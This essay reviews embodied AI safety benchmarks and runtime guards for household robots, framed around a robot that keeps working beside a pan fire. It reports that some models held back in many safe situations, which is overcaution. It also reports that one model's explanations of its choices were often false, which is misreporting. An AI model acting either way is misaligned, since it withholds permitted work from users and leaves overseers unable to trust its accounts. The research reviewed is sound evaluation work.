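A question about injuries alerts the model to a possible hazard, but a robot facing the flames on the hob gets no such prompt. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the robot's position. The model is given an instruction and images of a robot at work, and must decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, continue with precautions, recover from a failure by itself or call for human help. It must also explain the risk and propose the next action. In 540 of the tasks it sees a sequence of two to eight frames, so a hazard can develop as the robot works. The scores below are for these sequences, and a model passes each column only if it also passed the one before.

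| Model | Right kind of response | Right risk as well | Workable action as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.6% | 40.4% | 26.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 14.6% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

The first two are among the strongest general models available, and 61.5% was the best score of any model tested. RoboBrain was built for robots but is far smaller. Always choosing to continue with precautions would have scored 30.0% in the first column, about twice RoboBrain's score.

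The leading models lost most of their marks in the first column. The researchers checked a model's account of the risk only when it had chosen the right response, so we can't tell from these losses whether the models that chose badly had seen the danger.

Further tests measured whether the models were using the images. On single-image tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% with the full input and 32.3% with the instruction alone, so the wording revealed a good deal about the answer. On the sequences, it scored 57.4% with the full input, 22.2% without the images and 44.4% when the earlier frames were in the wrong order. Apparently it followed events as they unfolded, as a robot must when a pan starts to smoke. The four weaker models in this comparison made little use of the order. All the images came from a video generator, so real kitchens could be harder or easier.

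Models can also judge a place by its name. La Malfa and colleagues took the room a model had chosen as safest, swapped its name with another room's, and asked again, leaving the objects and doors unchanged. The open models switched to the room that now had the first room's name in 33% of runs, and the closed models did so in 22%. When the researchers only repeated the question, the rates were 9% and 5%. The effect was statistically significant in seven of the eleven models. A robot with this habit might treat a kitchen as risky because it is called a kitchen, and be slower to identify the danger of a burning pan that someone has carried into the dining room.

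### Dropping the instruction

In some of EmbodiSafety's sequences, the right response is to call for human help, for example because damage is continuing and the robot has no reliable remedy. Of all the benchmark tests, these are the most similar to the pan fire. Claude Opus 5.5 carried on with its task in only 3.8% of them, which is encouraging. RoboBrain did much worse, proceeding in 88.3% of all the sequences that called for refusing, asking, taking precautions or getting help.

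The best models had the opposite fault of being too cautious. Claude held back in 42.1% of the sequences where it was safe to proceed, and GPT-6 Astra in 26.3%. A home robot with this fault would often stop for harmless things such as birthday candles. Cui and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples. It no longer proceeded when caution was needed, but it held back in 71.9% of the harmless sequences.

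A multiple-choice list that includes calling for help gives the model a hint. *IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, provides no such list. It puts 388 hazards into 161 simulated household tasks, and the model has to plan and carry out each task one step at a time from images taken by five cameras. Many of the hazards appear only as the work proceeds. For instance, a robot fetching a plate for an apple finds that the plate is stained and has to wipe it before putting the apple down. Others involve a bottle of oil left on the stove, or a burner that has to be turned off after cooking.

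The researchers varied how much they told the model about safety. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| What the model was told | Finished the task | Finished it safely | Safety conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| To consider possible hazards | 81.3% | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| To list the hazards first, then plan | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.1% |
| Exactly which conditions to satisfy | 76.3% | 67.5% | 91.2% |

With only the general reminder, the best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 42.5% of the tasks safely. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing risks, and that capable models can deal with them once someone points them out. One would expect this from Dennett's example of the walking encyclopedia.

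Their conclusion about noticing hazards seems right, but a condition in the last row, such as "the stove is off", gives the model the precaution as well as the hazard. The 91.2% therefore shows that GPT-4o could follow safety instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have chosen the right precaution by itself.

Performance also depends on when the precaution is due. With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. Turning things off afterwards is part of the routine of cooking, and a model can do it from its record of what it has just done. Moving the oil before lighting the burner requires looking at the stove. Responding to a pan fire is more like moving the oil, because a robot loading plates could not infer the fire from its record.

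These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones might do much better. IS-Bench also simulates only changes that the robot itself causes, so a pan cannot catch fire on its own. The benchmark's hazards call for an extra step within the chore and seldom for abandoning it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that this makes them hard to handle with monitoring software that only blocks dangerous actions, because the robot is supposed to remove the hazard and then finish the job.

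### Choosing a response

In EmbodiSafety's sequences, Claude and GPT-6 Astra made far fewer mistakes after correctly choosing to call for human help than after correctly choosing to continue with precautions. When they had correctly chosen human help and identified the risk, their next action was wrong in 2.6% and 0% of cases, respectively. When they had correctly chosen to continue with precautions and identified the risk, their handling failed in 20.2% and 27.1% of cases. For the pan fire, this suggests that current models would be better at planning to raise the alarm than at planning to turn off the ring, slide a lid across and leave it there.

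*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tested planning without perception or physical control. Language models received information about a simulated home and produced actions, which the simulator executed. One task is to make toast when, unexpectedly, the bread is already in the toaster, and to switch the toaster off afterwards. In the harder of the two task sets, the best method planned one step at a time and had a stronger model criticise the result. It finished 54% of the tasks and met the safety requirements in 38%, or 28% without safety guidelines in the prompt. A method that wrote the whole plan in advance met them in only 8%, which is a bad sign for any robot that plans a chore once and does not revise the plan as it works.

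Fire hazards were among the hardest. The best method handled five of the 18 fire tasks safely, compared with seven of the ten water tasks, many of which only required turning a tap on or off. But it completed only six of the fire tasks, safely or not, so many of the failures may have come from trouble with the chore rather than ignorance of fire. The planner was GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model by 2025 standards.

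A model can also make a sensible decision but give false reasons for it. In the evacuation study, Gemini 4 Argon explored and mapped the buildings better than any other model. When the program kept its map, 74% of its choices were sensible, meaning that no other room it had entered was clearly better, compared with 42% for random choices. Yet 40% of the checkable claims in its explanations were false, the highest share among the eleven models. A robot's explanation of why it left the dishes may therefore be a poor guide to how it decided.

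### Between the planner and the arms

Google DeepMind separates planning from movement, as Figure does in Helix. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a vision-language model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the steps and a VLA that carries them out. Most of the benchmarks above test only something like the planner. Even if the planner makes the right decision about the fire, that decision can arrive late or require a movement that the VLA never learned.

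How quickly a robot responds to a hazard depends partly on how often its planner checks the room. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a design in which a planner calls the VLA for a limited stretch of movement and intervenes only occasionally. If each stretch lasts 20 seconds and the planner checks the room only between stretches, it will detect a fire after ten seconds on average. If it then takes six seconds to choose a response, the robot will have kept loading plates for about 16 seconds after the fire started. The system in *VoLo* (2026) reduces this delay by monitoring the room while the arm moves. It can also hold the robot still when it needs more time to plan.

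*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how thinking time affects a robot's safety. Eight vision-language models steered a simulated robot along busy city streets, in a world that either paused while the model thought or kept moving. In the most crowded streets, the models reached their destination on 91.3% of trips with pauses and 94.1% without. But without pauses, the share of trips free of any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was still thinking.

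Setting the models to reason for longer than usual raised collisions to 62.0 per trip. Anthropic's model Fable took 5.8 seconds per decision at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at the higher setting, where it made slightly more progress with each decision. A policy that issues 50 commands a second would send the arms about 290 commands in 5.8 seconds and 2,600 in 51.9 seconds.

A pavement full of pedestrians is a much harder test of speed than a kitchen, and the instructions for the two conditions also differed slightly. A few seconds' delay matters little if the robot is raising the alarm about a small pan fire, but a great deal if a toddler is reaching for the pan's handle.

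The missing movement is harder to fix. The planner passes its decision to the VLA as a short instruction, such as "slide the lid over the pan". The VLA may have put many lids into dishwasher racks without ever approaching a pan from the side to smother a fire. It might manage by combining movements it knows, as π0.7 seems to have done with the shirt. Or it might put the lid in the rack because that is the more familiar action. π0.5 similarly failed nearly every time the LIBERO-PRO tests gave it a new task in a familiar scene. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model, a VLA that runs on the robot, has a limited ability to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks.

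If the arms can't handle a lid reliably, a good planner would take that into account and have the robot put down the plate, back away and call someone. DeepMind released its latest safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether the planner refuses unsafe calls from a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Her announcement gives no scores. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. The robot does interrupt its task here, but its developers had decided in advance that it should stop when someone approaches.

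### The firefighting contest in Beijing

On 16 August 2026, humanoid robots attempted a simulated firefighting mission at a real fire brigade in Beijing, as part of the World Humanoid Robot Games. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that nine of 12 teams failed to complete it. Each robot had 30 minutes to find two mock hazardous substances and send pictures of them to the judges, find and close three open valves, and then find and use a fire extinguisher. Rain and changing light made objects harder to recognise. The robot from UniX AI, one of the three teams that finished, lined itself up correctly with the extinguisher only on the second of the three attempts its engineers had allowed.

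It's unclear how much of this the robots did by themselves. eWeek, relying on reporting by the Chinese newspaper Global Times, says some teams used virtual-reality equipment to adjust their robots shortly before their runs. The article doesn't establish whether anyone steered a robot during a run.

This makes the failures hard to interpret. If people were steering the robots, they did most of the seeing and choosing, and the failures would suggest problems with the hands, balance or remote connection. If the robots were autonomous, the failures could have come from almost any stage. A representative of the Tiangong team, whose robot completed one of the three parts, mentioned errors in both recognition and motion planning, so the hands weren't that robot's only problem.

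The contest also did not test whether a robot would stop another task to deal with a fire, which is where the robot by the dishwasher seems most likely to fail. The teams knew in advance that they had come to fight a fire. A robot could therefore win in Beijing and still keep loading plates at home while a pan burns beside it.

### Is it only the body that fails?

The maker of a robot that did that could argue that its planner understood the fire and only its body failed. In the terms used earlier, the robot would have the competence but not the performance. This claim is plausible, because robot hands work poorly and vision-language models correctly answer questions about burning oil.

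Results from benchmarks without a physical body count against poor physical execution as a general explanation for these failures. In IS-Bench, the simulator carries out the robot's basic skills, and GPT-4o still finished most tasks but only a third of them safely. EmbodiSafety requires no movement, and the best model got nearly four in ten of the sequences wrong. Poor execution might still explain the failures of a particular robot and planner, especially if the planner is one of the newest models and the emergency is as obvious as a fire.

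To settle it for that robot, engineers would have to present the same emergency in several forms. None of these benchmarks does so, and comparing a score from one with a score from another mixes up different models and different hazards. A fair comparison would use one robot, one kitchen and one kind of small, supervised fire:

1. **As a question.** The planner sees the robot's own camera images, and the engineers ask what someone should do about a pan fire.
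2. **As a planning task.** The planner sees the same images while its instruction is to load the dishwasher. Nobody mentions a fire, and the engineers record the next step it chooses.
3. **As a physical trial with the plan supplied.** The engineers give the VLA the correct steps one by one, and the robot has to carry them out.
4. **As a physical trial with a person steering.** An experienced operator controls the same arms through the same cameras.

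The robot would also face the fire with no help, which gives the overall success rate that the other four are meant to explain. The most informative patterns would be these:

| Question | Planning task | Plan supplied | Person steering | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Low | The body |
| High | High | Low | High | The VLA, which lacks the movements |
| High | Low | High | High | The planner, which has the knowledge but doesn't use it |
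| Low | Low | High | High | The planner, which lacks the knowledge |

Only the first row supports the maker's claim. In the second, the hands are good enough but the policy that controls them is not, so buying better hands would waste money. If all four scores were high and the robot still failed without help, the likely cause would be a problem in the connection between the planner and the VLA, such as the plan arriving too late.

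Sixty attempts at each form would usually be enough to tell an 80% success rate from a 50% one. The engineers would need to repeat the planning task with harmless surprises, such as birthday candles. They should also accept any safe response, so that a robot passes whether it covers the pan or backs away and raises the alarm.

GPT-4o's results in IS-Bench most resemble the third row, although nobody has tried the physical half of the comparison. Where the newest models would fall is an open question. The makers could answer part of it without a real fire, by showing the planner a video of a burning pan while its instruction is to load the dishwasher. If the planner's next step is to load another plate, improving the robot's hands won't fix the problem.

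## Whether a robot can notice that a situation is unfamiliar

A robot that doesn't know what to do about a burning pan could still respond sensibly if it could tell that the situation was beyond it. It could put down what it was carrying, back away and call someone. A new babysitter who smells gas and doesn't know where the valve is would reasonably do much the same. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) makes this ability a goal in its own right, aiming for robots that "know when they don't know".

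A robot shows some understanding when it recognises that it doesn't know what to do, though less than if it put out the fire. It only has to distinguish a kitchen it can deal with from one it can't, and act accordingly, which it can do without knowing about oil or lids.

### Distance, disagreement and signs of failure

The most direct method measures how far the current scene is from the training data. Distances between raw images are hard to interpret, so engineers usually compare the lists of numbers that the policy computes from the images. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance. If $e$ is the list for the current scene, $\mu$ the average list in the training data, and $\Sigma$ a table of how much the numbers vary, separately and together, the distance is

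$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e-\mu)}$$

This measures each number against its usual variation. Suppose one number tracks the brightness of the room, averaging 50 and typically varying by 20, while another also averages 50 but typically varies by only 2. A reading of 60 differs from the average by half the typical variation for the first number and by five times the typical variation for the second.

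Another method trains several copies of a policy on the same recordings, each from different random starting values, and checks whether they disagree. The copies propose similar movements in familiar scenes, where the data leave little room for choice, but may diverge in unfamiliar ones, so the robot can treat a wide spread as a warning. Training and running several large models takes a lot of computation. A less demanding version samples many movements from a single policy and checks whether its successive plans agree, but this can still be slow. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a method that draws 256 samples at every step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own detector, and usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished.

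Both methods could miss a pan fire. A small flame at the edge of the picture may change the policy's numbers less than a new tablecloth does. Copies of a policy trained on recordings without fires may also agree perfectly, because they all learned to load the next plate.

Failure detectors check for signs that a robot is doing badly. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on recordings of successful and failed attempts to predict from a policy's internal numbers whether an attempt will fail. In one policy, the internal numbers from failing attempts at different tasks fell in the same region. When the robot dropped a pot halfway through a task, the numbers moved into that region. They therefore contained some information about the failure, although the policy had no way to report it.

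*SAFE* also compares the three approaches in simulation. In the table below, 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 means that every failed attempt got a higher warning score than every successful one.

| Method | Tasks the detector had seen | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Distance to the most similar examples | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Spread of several sampled movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
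| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The distance methods' scores drop the most on new tasks. For one policy, the Mahalanobis score fell from 88.4 to 52.8, so it barely distinguished success from failure. A method that flags everything unfamiliar is least useful to a robot that often copes with unfamiliar things.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must go before the robot raises the alarm. Many of them use conformal prediction, a general procedure for turning any rough measure of uncertainty into one with a statistical guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps, which for a dishwashing robot would be these:

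1. Choose a score that is higher for stranger runs, such as the largest distance reached while loading the dishwasher.
2. Record the score on $n$ ordinary runs that played no part in training.
3. Choose the rate of false alarms to accept, $\alpha$. Put the scores in ascending order and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
4. Raise the alarm whenever a new run scores above $\hat{q}$.

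If the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, then

$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le \hat{q}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose the engineers record 99 ordinary runs and accept a 5% false alarm rate. The threshold is then the 95th lowest score. If the next run is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among all the runs. The alarm goes off only if the score ranks in the top five, which happens 5% of the time, however well or badly the score detects unfamiliar situations.

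The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of all 100 runs would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that a change in the distribution breaks this assumption. A run with a pan fire is not exchangeable with 99 uneventful ones, so the guarantee does not cover whether the fire will raise the alarm. A detector that went off at random in 5% of runs would satisfy the guarantee and miss 95% of fires.

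A new setting can also push false alarms above the intended limit. Xu and colleagues set thresholds from a real robot's successful runs in familiar conditions, then gave it a crumpled towel to fold with an unfamiliar spatula lying nearby, or a spill to wipe with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. At times the detectors flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. The researchers suggest that these successful runs looked like failures because the robot moved slowly and jerkily. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but such runs can't be collected in advance for an unforeseen emergency.

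Their detectors averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots, using the best score for each test. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.) The researchers also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images, so a detector using them could miss a visible danger such as a fire.

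Ren and colleagues apply conformal prediction to a robot's plans. A language model proposes several next steps and gives its confidence in each, and the robot keeps every step whose confidence is above a threshold set using calibration examples. If it keeps exactly one, it goes ahead, and otherwise it asks a person. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the instruction is to put the bowl in the microwave. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. In their experiments, this method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tried. But if the model gives "pick up the next plate" a confidence of 0.97 during a fire, the robot keeps only that step and doesn't ask anyone. Conformal prediction guarantees that the kept steps will include a correct one at a chosen rate, but only if new scenarios come from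 the same distribution as the calibration examples.

### A strange bird and a nearby tree

Sinha and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar input matters only if it makes the whole system perform badly. They imagine a delivery drone whose cameras fail to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed. The drone will probably be fine, but it may crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree. A monitor that treats both misses alike will either stop the drone unnecessarily or fail to prevent a crash. Engineers need to measure how an error in one part of the system affects what the robot does next.

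A robot that has never seen a purple colander might still be able to load the dishwasher around it. *SAFE* similarly says that engineers should not simply treat unseen tasks as failures.

This is a good reason to prefer failure detectors to novelty detectors for ordinary chores, but it doesn't help the robot notice the fire. As in the earlier work on learning from failures, failure here means not completing the task. If a robot loads plates smoothly beside a burning pan, its internal numbers could stay well away from any region associated with failure. Performance in a fire also includes what happens to the house and the people in it.

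### Guards that watch for danger

A runtime guard is a separate model that monitors the robot at work and raises an alarm or intervenes when it classifies the situation as unsafe. Guards are usually vision-language models, so they may be able to use what they learned about fires from the web. They also don't have to balance safety against finishing a household task, because they only monitor the robot.

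*EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as guards on 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint, half in homes and half in factories. Each video lasts five seconds, and the guard judges it half a second at a time without seeing what comes next. Many scenarios differ from each other in one visible detail. In one set, a robot chops vegetables while a person's hand rests beside the board, touches the edge of the blade's path or crosses it. A guard that raises the alarm at every knife therefore loses marks on the harmless versions.

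| Guard | Balanced accuracy on whole videos | First alarm within 0.5 seconds of the hazard | First alarm before the hazard | Alarm in a safe video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.2% | 51.5% | 28.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 87.1% | 40.1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.5% | 42.1% | 39.0% | 64.6% |

The first column overstates how well the guards perform, because it counts a dangerous video as a success even if the guard raised the alarm before anything dangerous happened. The best guard raised its first alarm at the right moment in only 53.5% of dangerous videos. Allowing a full second of leeway raised the best result to 57.3%. A few seconds' delay would usually be acceptable for a pan fire, so missed hazards and needless alarms matter more than timing.

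Every model missed hazards that depended on context more often than obvious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 28.7% of the dangerous half-seconds in the contextual scenes and 11.0% in the obvious ones. Some models also made errors when a scene contained a misleading sign, such as a sticker reading "COLD — SAFE" on a steaming kettle. With misleading signs, one small model missed 23.4% of the hazards it had caught when the signs were truthful. The stronger models mostly still caught the hazard, but some of them raised far more alarms in safe scenes with a misleading sign. Nearly all the videos came from a video generator. The models ranked in much the same order on 20 real clips, but that is too few to show how often a guard would be right in a real home.

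In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on speed, and pair a fast model with a larger, slower one to monitor for danger. The fast model labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot immediately, while a yellow label triggers the larger model to reason about the danger as the fast one continues monitoring. On 438 videos of robots doing dangerous things at home, the pair took 3.10 seconds to respond on average, about half as long as a single large model used for comparison.

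The pair scored only 24.9 out of 100, and the best single model, InternVL3.5-8B, only 28.4. A warning earned full marks only if it came after the danger became visible and at least 0.2 seconds before harm was unavoidable. InternVL3.5-8B warned too early in 54% of the videos and missed the hazard in 9%, while the pair warned too early in 25% and missed it in 32%. Every video contained a hazard, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often either would interrupt a robot that was acting safely. The slow model received only the last two frames, and in one case it missed a hazard because the important clue had appeared earlier. A guard like this might not connect a smoking pan with someone turning the hob ring to full five minutes before.

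Models can also miss unexpected events. In *FAER*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,323 simulated household episodes in which a robot drops something, fails to grasp it or looks for it in the wrong place. They asked models whether anything unexpected had happened. Half the test cases were normal, so guessing would score 50%. The average accuracy was 56.1%, and the average model detected only 35.3% of the failures. One version of Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" so rarely that it detected 0.23% of them. The best results from images were 70.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 70.6% for GPT-4o.

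Poor visual perception explains only part of this. Some language models received accurate written descriptions of the scene from the simulator instead of pictures, and the best still scored only 73.9%. To detect that something has gone wrong, a model also has to compare what happened with what should have happened.

None of these tests included the newest general models, which may do better. A dropped salmon is also much harder to notice than a fire. But the results give a rough idea of the error rates to expect from a home robot, and because emergencies are rare, even much lower rates would be a problem.

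### Six hundred false alarms

Suppose a robot meets one emergency in 10,000 hours of work. Its guard checks the room once a minute, catches every emergency, and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of ordinary checks. In 10,000 hours it makes 600,000 checks, so it raises about

$$600{,}000 \times 0.001 = 600$$

false alarms for each real one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that there is an emergency is 1 in 601, or about 0.17%. A robot that works four hours a day would raise a false alarm every four days or so for nearly seven years before the first real emergency. By then, most owners would have stopped looking up.

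Current guards are far from a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the least alarm-prone of the capable models in EgoSafetyBench, raised an alarm in 5.9% of half-second segments from plainly safe scenes. At one check a minute, that rate would produce about three and a half false alarms an hour.

If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to one in a million checks, or about 0.6 for every real emergency. But errors a minute apart are rarely independent, because the birthday candles that caused the first false alarm, for example, are often still burning. A second check helps more if it would fail for different reasons, as a heat sensor above the hob would.

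How many false alarms a household can tolerate depends mostly on how the robot responds to them. If it pauses for ten seconds to look around, 600 false alarms take up 100 minutes in 10,000 hours, but if it calls the fire brigade, even one a year is too many. It therefore makes sense for a robot to start with the least disruptive responses and move on to more disruptive ones only as the evidence grows.

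### After the alarm

Stopping is the usual simple response, and it is nearly always safe beside a dishwasher. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor indicates that the learned parts are unreliable. Standing still is also an action, and a robot that freezes beside a burning pan may block the way to the hob. If it is helping someone out of the bath, freezing could leave them half standing, and letting go would be worse. Sinha and colleagues say engineers need to check that a fallback creates no hazards of its own, such as a drone making an emergency landing on a busy road.

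To choose a fallback, a robot needs to know roughly what is wrong, and detectors are much worse at identifying this than at noticing that something is wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that tries to do both. On a real robot, it named the right type of failure in 54.3% of seen cases but 21.7% of unseen ones, where random guessing would score 20%. Its top three choices included the right type in 70.4% of unseen cases, compared with 60% for random guessing. This detector therefore offers very little help in choosing a fallback in unseen situations, where the robot most needs a suitable one.

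Passing the problem to a person avoids some of this difficulty. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered owners remote sessions, booked in advance, in which a 1X employee would guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Booking a session is reasonable for a new chore, but a fire needs someone to respond within seconds. That person would have to see through the robot's cameras, work out what was happening and act through the robot's hands, while relying on the household's internet connection.

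False alarms make it expensive to keep staff ready to answer calls. At the error rates in the example above, 10,000 robots that each work four hours a day would make about 2,400 needless calls a day and four necessary ones. Staff who answer 600 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them quickly, as the owner would. A regional emergency would also bring many real calls at once, as the San Francisco power cut did for Waymo.

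For a pan fire, the best plan is probably to alert the people in the house first and the remote staff second. This does almost no harm if the fire turns out to be candles, but it fails if nobody is at home, or if the only person there can't get up.

### Does noticing count as understanding?

A robot's guard that only cuts the power when a score crosses a threshold deserves about as much credit for understanding as a smoke alarm. A smoke alarm can wake a household, but nobody thinks it understands kitchens, because it responds to smoke in the same way whatever the cause and whoever is in the room.

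Noticing that something is wrong can show some understanding, even without a fitting response. A babysitter who smells gas and stands in the hall, unsure whom to ring, understands more than one who carries on watching television. Her understanding would show if, for instance, she stopped someone from lighting a cigarette. A robot that stops beside the fire might have recognised that the flames could spread, or only that the image looked odd. It would stop in either case, so stopping alone is weak evidence of understanding.

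Engineers could get better evidence by keeping the strange event the same and changing what the robot is doing when it happens. They might play an alarm sound that was not in its training while its grippers are empty, while it is carrying a pot of hot soup, and while it is supporting a weighted dummy on the stairs. In the first case it should stop and call someone, in the second it should set the pot down first, and in the third it should keep hold of the dummy while calling. No single fixed fallback produces all three responses. A robot that chose correctly each time, without rehearsing these cases, would show some understanding of what would happen if it stopped, even if it never identified the sound.
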